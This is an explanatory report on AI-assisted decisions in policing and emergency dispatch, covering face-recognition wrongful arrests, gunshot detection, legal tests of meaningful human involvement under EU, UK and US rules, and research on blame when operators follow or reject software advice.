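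After a facial recognition search, police often put the candidate's photograph in a lineup and show it to a witness. If the witness picks the candidate, this doesn't independently confirm the software's match, because both selections depend on the person looking like the culprit. The software and the witness can easily pick the same innocent lookalike.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of the suspect's guilt is 50% before the lineup, and that the witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. The value of the pick depends on how often the witness would pick an innocent suspect:

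odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × P(pick | guilty) ÷ P(pick | innocent)

If police found the suspect through a tip unrelated to his looks, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance of guilt from 50% to 86%. If software found him by his face, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 45% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance of guilt only to 57%, even though the witness is just as honest and sure.

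Police can make a witness identification an even weaker test by helping the witness. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in the St. Louis area over a 2020 assault on a security guard. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes the image used for the facial recognition search as a grainy picture, taken from above, of a man in a hood and a medical mask. Nothing besides the match had pointed to Gatlin. The victim had a brain injury and repeatedly said he could not remember his attackers. When shown six photographs, he first leaned towards another man, then wavered. An officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing, and he finally chose Gatlin. Gatlin's lawyer later obtained the body-camera recording. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and the criminal case ended the next month.

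In Dillon's case, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* says that police obtained a warrant using only the match and a restaurant employee's choice from a lineup. The warrant application allegedly left out evidence in his favour. The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away and said he had never been to the town. A search of number-plate records had not found his car nearby. These are claims in a lawsuit filed in June 2026. If they are true, the police had already done an independent check and ignored the result.

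### A match that may have been correct

The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, shows that better face recognition would not prevent every wrongful arrest. US Marshals arrested her in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, after bank records indicated that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts.

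Police searched for the face on a fake identity card the thief had used, and the software returned a photograph that Lipps had posted on social media. Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), citing ABC News, reports that Fargo's police chief at the time admitted his officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the bank's security footage. He also pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card did not necessarily use it. The thief might have copied Lipps's picture from the internet. If so, the police would have mistaken a correct face match for proof that she was the thief.

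Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that the woman in the footage looked different and lacked her neck tattoo. She also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, as Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* recounts. The two departments had the same match, so they differed in what they required before acting. The complaint cites West Fargo and state policies that bar relying on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, but the detective who sought the warrant worked for Fargo.

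Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research and advocacy group, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face-recognition match. The true number is probably higher because police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI, according to a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches led to correct arrests. The cases do show that the same failure has recurred for years, at some public expense. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail.

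### Detroit's settlement

Detroit has adopted one of the stricter versions of the rule that a face recognition match cannot be the sole ground for an arrest. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition had produced his name, and a security contractor had then picked his photograph from a lineup. She had seen only the video of the theft, so she was in effect repeating the software's comparison.

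Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change of policy. Its police may not arrest anyone on a face-recognition result alone, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They may hold such a lineup only if independent and reliable evidence already links the person the software matched to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the terms for four years.

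The ban on the lineup is the important part of Detroit's rule because it would have stopped the arrests of Gatlin and Dillon, provided that officers followed it. A rule against relying "solely" on a match would have allowed both arrests, because police could point to a witness in each case.

### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers may have instructions to treat a facial recognition match as conclusive. They use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search government records for a match. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could disregard evidence of American citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicated that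 the person was a foreigner.

This is a political opponent's report of what officials told him, which is weaker evidence than a written order. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, describes Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool for verifying identity and immigration status. It says the app has a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration data. This description covers accuracy but not what an officer should do when a match conflicts with a birth certificate.

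A high threshold reduces false matches but does not eliminate them. 404 Media later reported that two scans of the same detained woman returned two different names, both wrong. A correct match can also mislead, as it may have done with Lipps, if it leads to an old immigration record for someone who has since become a citizen. If Thompson's account is accurate, the app is an authoritative system in the strict sense, because officers may set aside documents that could correct it.

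### Gunshot detection

Acoustic gunshot detectors report where a gun may have been fired, not who fired it. Microphones across a neighbourhood pick up a bang, and software estimates where it came from. In the best-known system, ShotSpotter, a company employee listens to the recording before the alert goes to the police. Officers then check the alert by going to the place and looking, which makes it easier to justify as a lead than a name from a database.

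Police who respond to gunshot alerts usually find no evidence of a shooting. Chicago's Inspector General reported in August 2021 that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of the 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter had confirmed as probable gunshots over 17 months. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found that between 8% and 20% of alerts in selected months were confirmed as shootings. The rest were not all false alarms, because a gunman can fire into the air and leave before officers arrive. But police cannot tell those alerts from ones set off by fireworks, so they have to send officers to all of them.

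Chicago's Inspector General also found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area to justify stopping or patting down people there. This turns a lead about one sound in one place into a reason to suspect anyone nearby. If most alerts cannot be confirmed, their frequency is not good evidence against a particular pedestrian.

The best argument for gunshot detectors is that they can get help to the wounded faster, since many shootings are reported late or not at all. In Camden, New Jersey, Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) found that gunshot victims reached hospital sooner when ShotSpotter had detected the shooting, but they did not find a clear reduction in deaths. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found, however, that after Chicago introduced ShotSpotter, police reached the scene of other urgent 911 calls almost two minutes later on average, apparently because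 the alerts kept officers busy. In Kansas City, Missouri, Eric Piza and colleagues found that police collected more ballistic evidence with the detectors, but that shootings did not fall.

On this evidence, a gunshot alert is a reasonable basis for sending officers to look for a victim, if the city can spare them, but a poor basis for searching the people they find there.

### What independent corroboration would require

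The sole-ground rule works only if the second piece of evidence could show that the first is wrong. A practical test is to suppose that the match is wrong and ask whether the new evidence would still be likely to point to the same person. If so, the new evidence adds little.

| Evidence added to a face-recognition match | Independent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A witness picks the candidate from a lineup | No | The software chose him because he looks like the culprit |
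| A second officer compares the same two photographs | Hardly | The same resemblance can mislead both officers |
| The candidate has been arrested before | No, if the database holds police mugshots | Everyone in the database has been arrested before |
| Phone, bank or number-plate records place him at the scene | Yes | They do not depend on his face |
| Police find the stolen goods in his possession | Yes | An innocent lookalike would be unlikely to have them |

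The second row also applies to the two-person check that EU law requires for some biometric matches. Two people may catch a careless comparison, but neither can tell from a photograph that someone was 1,200 miles away.

Corroboration also has to come before the arrest. Lipps spent months in jail before her bank records cleared her, although a detective could have sought them before she was arrested. And police have to report evidence both for and against their theory. Automation bias makes officers more likely to stop looking once a witness agrees with the software, and they may then have several pieces of evidence that all rest on one resemblance.

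Police can fairly argue that solving crimes, and solving them quickly, also protects the public. A rapist they could have found sooner may attack someone else within days, and a blurred image may be the only lead. West Fargo's caution may have spared an innocent woman, but it did not catch the thief. If a rule made detectives ignore matches, some people would be harmed by crimes that police could have prevented, even if nobody could identify those victims.

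The sole-ground rule does not require that, however. A detective can start work on a match at once by requesting records, checking alibis or watching an address. The rule delays only the arrest, and for a bank theft several weeks old, a few more days would have done little harm. The delay is harder to defend when the suspect is holding a kidnapped child. Police might then reasonably go straight to the address, while treating the match as a possible lead that they still need to check.

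Weapon alerts leave even less time for corroboration, too little to wait for bank records. Someone has to check the alert quickly using a better source, such as a live view from another camera or a call to a member of staff at the door. At Kenwood, a careful look at the picture was enough and took about two minutes. The first officer arrived about two minutes after the police sent him. A force could therefore send officers immediately and have reviewers check the alert while the officers drive, but only if the reviewers can speak directly to the officers and the officers know that the report is an unconfirmed computer alert.

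Courts and defence lawyers can check whether corroboration was independent only if police record when they ran the search, what image they used, who else was on the candidate list and what the witness saw first. Gatlin's lawyer could challenge the lineup because a camera had recorded it. If police don't record their use of AI, a judge may see only a confident witness and have no way of knowing that police found the suspect through a software search.

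## Legal tests of whether a person made the decision

Detroit's ban on arrests based only on a face-recognition match is meant to ensure that a person makes the decision. Several broader laws have the same aim, so lawmakers and courts have had to work out when a person has really decided. This matters because people often gain extra rights when a machine decides about them, such as the right to an explanation or to a fresh human review. An agency that can show that a person decided may owe them neither. EU data-protection law, UK law, the rules for US federal agencies and the EU's AI Act all use different tests.

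### A credit score that was itself a decision

The leading European case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after receiving a poor report on her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in general terms, but refused to say which facts it had used or how much weight it gave them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

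The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, which reprints the judgment, explains that companies had generally assumed this rule did not apply to them if a human made the final decision. A bank employee had made the final decision about OQ's loan, but on 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that having a human at the last step did not keep companies outside the rule.

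The court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the court held can include calculating a probability about someone. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly, and here the court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another organisation "draws strongly" on it.

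The court was also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment did not make credit scores illegal, because the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, as long as there are safeguards. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores.

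In effect, the court considered the score's de facto authority rather than the employee's formal authority. But a high refusal rate overstates the score's influence if staff would have refused many of the same people anyway, and the court did not specify a threshold for "strongly".

In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does. This creates a practical difficulty because the scoring company has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the result. One solution he considers is to treat every credit score as a decision. A supplier of dispatch software has a similar problem, because it cannot tell from the product whether a centre's dispatchers will weigh the output or simply follow it.

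### From banks to ambulances and police

The judgment applies most directly to ambulance services, which normally process patients' data under the GDPR. It is still unclear how closely staff must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. In the Swedish trial, staff who could see the risk score followed it in about four cases out of five, which is a large share but probably not "almost all".

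Police work against crime falls under a separate law, Directive 2016/680. Its similarly worded Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A court might well interpret the shared phrase "based solely on automated processing" the same way as in SCHUFA's case.

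But the court's argument about a gap in protection is weaker for police. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and each could refer OQ to the other. When a ministry runs a scoring system for its own police, as Spain's does with VioGén, the state knows how the system produces the score and can explain it. The directive also lets countries withhold information if disclosing it would obstruct an investigation. A directive works mainly through national legislation, so the result may depend on what each country has authorised.

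### The UK test: meaningful human involvement

British law has a more direct test. Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* cover police and other law-enforcement bodies and have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

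The police rules cover only "significant" decisions, those with an adverse legal effect or a "similarly significant adverse effect". The UK's general data-protection rules, which cover ambulance services, do not require the effect to be adverse.

Under the new sections, which replaced one headed "Right not to be subject to automated decision-making", police may now make a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement, provided they have safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The rule is stricter if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data used to identify someone. Police then need either the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

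Police need not provide the safeguards if withholding them is necessary for purposes such as avoiding harm to an investigation, protecting public security or protecting other people's rights. They must instead reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement.

The exemption is useful because police cannot reasonably ask a suspect to comment on a plan to arrest him. However, it allows the first human check to come after the decision has taken effect. Reconsideration can end a wrongful detention, but it may come too late for someone police wrongly left without protection. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days. The person may also never learn that software made the original decision, and so may not know to complain.

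### What the UK regulator counts as meaningful

The Act does not define "meaningful", although a minister can make regulations on the point if Parliament approves them. The most detailed account comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, in draft guidance on the general rules. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

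- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The person must also review the decision before the organisation applies it to anyone. Designing the system does not count as involvement, and neither does entering data if the software then decides. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did.

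This list includes most of the six practical conditions for an override in some form. It does not mention time or penalties for disagreement, although a person with ten seconds per case can hardly review the relevant data.

The draft also distinguishes making an automated decision from automatically applying a rule that a human has set. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the shop made the decision. By the same logic, software that sends an ambulance to everyone over 50 with chest pain would be applying the medical director's decision, while software that estimates a caller's risk from everything they say would be making its own.

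The guidance was still a draft in mid-June 2026. The ICO was consulting on it and planned to withdraw the previous version once the new one was final (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The guidance does not cover police work, for which the ICO has a separate guide. But the police rules also use the phrase "meaningful human involvement", so the criteria are a reasonable indication of how the ICO would interpret it there.

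The ICO has also examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers thought the software only supported their decisions, but the evidence suggested that it was often making them. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though she made them herself.

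The same person using the same system can therefore make the decision about one candidate but merely approve the machine's decision about the next. Police are likely to give most attention to high risk scores, so people with low scores are the most likely to get only a glance.

### US federal agencies: a "principal basis"

The rules for US federal agencies, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, focus on the role an AI's output plays in a decision. AI is "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The wording "a principal basis" allows for the output to be one of several principal bases. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

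OMB presumes that many public-safety uses of AI are high-impact when the output is a principal basis for what the agency does. These uses include safety-critical functions of emergency services and, in law enforcement, risk assessments of individuals, biometric identification and weapon detection. An agency that thinks one of these uses does not meet the definition of high-impact has to document why.

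OMB requires an agency to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. An official must also sign an impact assessment to accept the risk. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI. However, OMB does not require human approval for every action. For example, a safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm, but the agency must still arrange appropriate oversight.

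Small, short pilots are exempt from these requirements under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) expects agencies to use this discretion unevenly because their expertise and resources vary so much. She lists waivers as "undisclosed" for the Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration officers use Mobile Fortify.

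M-25-21 does not bind city police forces or county 911 centres, which handle most American emergencies.

### When a review supplies its own reasons

OMB does not explain how much an official must do before an output stops being a principal basis. Kupor (2026), director of the US Office of Personnel Management, addresses this question for recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. In his view, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The official's work then supplies "the decision's own justification".

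Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal". If officials approve outputs without looking at the underlying records, the output remains a principal basis for the decision, regardless of the formal procedure. The same is true if an official rejects a candidate and merely repeats the software's reasons. In checks before a job offer, the absence of a software warning cannot replace an official's required certification. A similar rule would help dispatchers who are tempted to treat a missing alert as proof that a caller is safe.

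The test gives officials a concrete task, but a justification on file does not show what caused the decision. An officer who sees a low risk score may feel reassured and then notice the facts that support it. If the score had been high, he might have picked out different facts from the same interview, and his notes would have looked just as independent of the score.

Kupor also thinks software that ranks candidates can avoid the high-impact label if, among other conditions, an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the candidate's answers. If this condition were applied to a police risk form, an officer could meet it by checking that the software had added up the points correctly, which would not show whether the woman was safe.

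His reading covers only hiring. It is the personnel office's view, not an official OMB determination, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

### The EU AI Act: the system's purpose

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies systems mainly by what their makers intend them to do. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems meant to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or to decide who gets help first. The list also includes AI that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

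Having a human make the decision does not change a system's risk classification. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid the label. One example in the Commission's *Essential Services* is software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency. The Commission considers this software high-risk although it only assists. The Copenhagen software closely matches this example.

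By contrast, the Commission places a tool that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords outside this category, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. The distinction is slight, since a call-taker who sees the words "not breathing" highlighted learns much the same as one who sees an alert.

The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines will not be binding even when final, and that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

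Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum time for a review.

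A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a search for a face from a camera image. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. But the rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. These authorities are the most likely to run such searches, so the exception could remove much of the protection. Another provision prohibits police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a face search in recorded images.

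The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but Mondaq reports an agreement in principle on 7 May to defer them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy) says that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

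### Forty seconds

Suppose a police officer interviews a woman whose former husband has threatened her. He enters her answers, including one about the man's mental health, into a risk form, and AI software rates her risk as low. The officer has the power to change the rating, but he accepts it forty seconds later without rereading his notes or recording a reason. The woman receives advice and a phone number, but no patrols.

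In an EU country, the SCHUFA judgment would apply only by analogy. A court that followed its reasoning would pay less attention to the officer's forty-second review than to how often women with low ratings get patrols. If they almost never do, the rating plays a "determining role", and producing it might itself count as the decision, even if the officer had spent an hour on his review.

In the UK, the officer's own conduct matters most. He had the authority to change the rating, but his quick acceptance resembles the manager's glance at the red candidates, and entering the answers would not count as involvement under the ICO's criteria. His best defence is that he had already assessed the danger to the woman during a long interview, so forty seconds was enough to compare the rating with his own view. This could well be true, but the force would struggle to show it without a note of what he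 considered.

If his involvement was not meaningful, the next issue is whether the low rating had an "adverse" effect. The force could argue that the rating took nothing away from her, because she had no patrols before. Denying protection to someone in danger is probably adverse, but the Act does not settle the point. If the effect was adverse and significant, the force would need a law authorising the decision or the necessary explicit consent, because the form used health data. It would also owe her the safeguards, unless it could rely on the exemption and have a person reconsider her case promptly.

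M-25-21 would apply only if the officer worked for a federal agency, such as the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which polices some reservations. By Kupor's reasoning, the rating was a principal basis for the decision because the file contains no other justification. The result might have been different if the officer had written that the former husband was in custody and explained why this made an attack unlikely.

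Under the AI Act, the software would be high-risk however long the officer took to accept its rating. One quick acceptance would not prove that oversight had failed, but if officers across the force accepted thousands of ratings in forty seconds each, that would be much stronger evidence that they lacked the time or training to oversee the system.

| Law | Does it apply to the officer? | What matters most | Effect of a careful, recorded review |
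|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | Through national police law, with SCHUFA as an analogy | How far the outcome depends on the rating | Perhaps none, if low ratings still settle nearly every case |
| UK Data Protection Act | Yes, if he works for a UK force | Whether his involvement was meaningful | The rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply |
| M-25-21 | Only if he works for a US federal agency | Whether the output is a principal basis | The use may no longer be high-impact |
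| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | The software's intended purpose | Still high-risk, but better oversight |

### Where the tests conflict

Under all four laws, a human click is not enough to show that the software played only a minor part. The laws differ when people review cases carefully but nearly always agree with the software. For example, officers might reread every file and still keep 97% of low ratings because the ratings are usually right. The officers made those decisions under the UK test, but under the SCHUFA reasoning the ratings might still count as decisions because the outcome almost always matches them.

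The SCHUFA approach is better for a woman who wants to know why her rating is low, because she needs an explanation of the software even if an officer read her file carefully. The UK test is more useful for finding out whether anyone who could have noticed a mistake looked for one.

The laws also share some gaps. A right to contest a decision is of little use to a caller who does not know that software assessed the call and raised no alert. Fixed rules can also fall outside the laws, because M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the ICO's draft treats the automatic use of such a rule as a human decision. Yet a dispatcher bound by a fixed rule may have no more freedom to help a particular caller than one bound by an AI score.

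## Responsibility when advice is followed or refused

Suppose a caller says her 58-year-old husband has stomach pain and a cold sweat. Software gives the call a low priority and the dispatcher accepts it. An ambulance arrives after 50 minutes, and the man dies of a heart attack. Even if a court could say whether the dispatcher or the software made the decision, people might still disagree about who is accountable, because "accountable" can refer to moral blame, legal liability, or a duty to explain what happened and correct the cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) similarly separates moral responsibility, liability, and the responsibilities that come with a role.

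Liability, blame and the duty to explain a decision can fall on different parties. The ambulance service may have to pay compensation even if none of its staff deserves blame. The software's supplier may be the only one who can explain why the software gave a call low priority, even if the dispatcher broke a rule. If the service dismisses the dispatcher and changes nothing else, the software will treat the next such call the same way.

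*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual philosophical view that a person is morally responsible for a harm only if they helped to cause it and understood enough about the situation. The dispatcher helped to cause the delay. But if nobody had told her that the software underrates heart attacks without chest pain, and she had no time to read the transcript, she probably did not understand enough to deserve much blame.

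### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the aircraft's nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing.

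Elish attributes part of the blame that fell on the pilots to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so officially only the pilots could have failed. A contract for dispatch software could have the same effect if it describes the software as advisory and every decision as a human's, because any death that followed bad advice would then count as human error.

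In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Uber's software had misidentified her. The car's built-in emergency braking would probably have stopped it in time, but did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver was later charged with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). Video showed her looking down before the impact, so she may well have deserved some blame, but she had not chosen to run the car without its emergency braking.

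Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator, as it did in the 1980s after a software fault in a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. Elish notes that these accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had spent months looking for the cause. Her examples are too few to show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but they suggest that an emergency service should avoid naming a culprit in the first days after a death.

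### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. As *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explains them, tracking requires the system to respond to relevant facts and human reasons, and tracing requires a responsible person or institution to understand the system. Here "system" includes the staff and their rules as well as the software.

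We can test tracking in the heart-attack case by changing the facts. Suppose the man's wife had added that his lips were turning blue. If the software would have raised his priority, or the dispatcher would have noticed and moved him up, the system could respond to that reason. But if the software analysed only the first minute of the call and managers expected dispatchers to work from the top of the list, nothing his wife said after that minute could have moved him up. The system would then fail the tracking condition, even if it ranked most calls well.

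Tracing depends on who understood the danger. Suppose the supplier had mentioned the problem with heart attacks on page 40 of a manual that the dispatcher never saw, and the service's medical director had approved the software because its average accuracy was good. Nobody at the service would have understood the risk to this patient, so the decision could not be traced to anyone there. If the director had read page 40 and approved the software anyway because he expected it to save more patients than it harmed, the decision would trace back to him, and he would have to justify it.

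The dispatcher would more plausibly be to blame if her training had covered this weakness and she had heard about the cold sweat in time to act on it.

The two conditions don't guarantee a good outcome, because a person who understands a responsive system can still make a mistake. They also don't specify whose reasons the system should respond to. For example, the man's wife wants an ambulance at once, while the director wants to keep one free for the next cardiac arrest.

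If the tracing condition fails, there may be nobody to blame. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish this "culpability gap" from gaps where nobody can explain a decision or nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Even when no one deserves blame, a service can close the other two gaps by making one person responsible for investigating deaths and another for acting on warnings.

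*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) measures an operator's causal responsibility mathematically, by her unique contribution to the outcome. In its control-room example, the alerts were so much better than the operator's own judgement that a rational operator would always obey them. Her causal responsibility was therefore zero. A dispatcher whose employer requires her to follow every output also has no causal responsibility. But if a dispatcher is free to disagree and has evidence that the software lacks, such as the sound of the patient's breathing, her contribution isn't zero, and she may deserve blame for ignoring that evidence.

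### Feeling responsible without a real choice

Faas and colleagues tested whether people feel less responsible when software restricts their options. They analysed answers from 274 of the 280 people they recruited online. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. The screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

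In the first nine situations, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced at least one. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with only one possible action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about why it happened. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. Participants' views of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The results for the AI's responsibility are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change while its results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

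Faas and colleagues describe a dilemma in which restricting a person's options can make a system safer but leave that person without a real choice, and so not genuinely responsible, when one purpose of human oversight is to have someone who is. In the experiment, people with one option made the best decisions. People with two or four options kept their sense of responsibility but decided no better than people with all six.

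The participants were not professionals, and nobody could get hurt. Those with more options had also made more mistakes in the first nine situations, which may have affected how responsible they felt at the end.

People can also feel responsible for outcomes they could not have changed. No participant could have prevented the final crash, yet those with several useless options felt more responsible than those with one. A dispatcher might similarly blame herself for a death because her screen offered several choices, even if none would have saved the patient. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices."

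### Why it can be safer to follow advice

A dispatcher who rejects advice has to defend the decision alone if the patient dies, like the bail judges who lost their protection from blame when they went against a recommendation. The best experimental evidence on this difference in blame between following and rejecting advice comes from medicine.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to act as potential jurors. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received an AI recommendation for either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability. The researchers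 excluded 704 people, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356 in the analysis.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

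| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

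For the same dose, every group gave the doctor a higher average rating when the AI had agreed, though two of the German differences were not statistically significant. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's average rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. The effect may have been smaller in 2023 because attitudes had changed or because the two samples differed.

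The incentive to accept advice was strongest when the AI recommended standard care. A doctor who rejected that advice went against both the AI and normal practice, and in 2020 the average rating fell from 5.77 to 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who gave the standard one instead gained no clear protection in any of the four groups. Emergency dispatchers may often face the stronger incentive, since software priorities will usually match the official protocol.

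Tobia and colleagues point out that a professional's risk also depends on how likely the decision is to cause harm:

risk of blame = chance of harm × chance of blame if harm occurs

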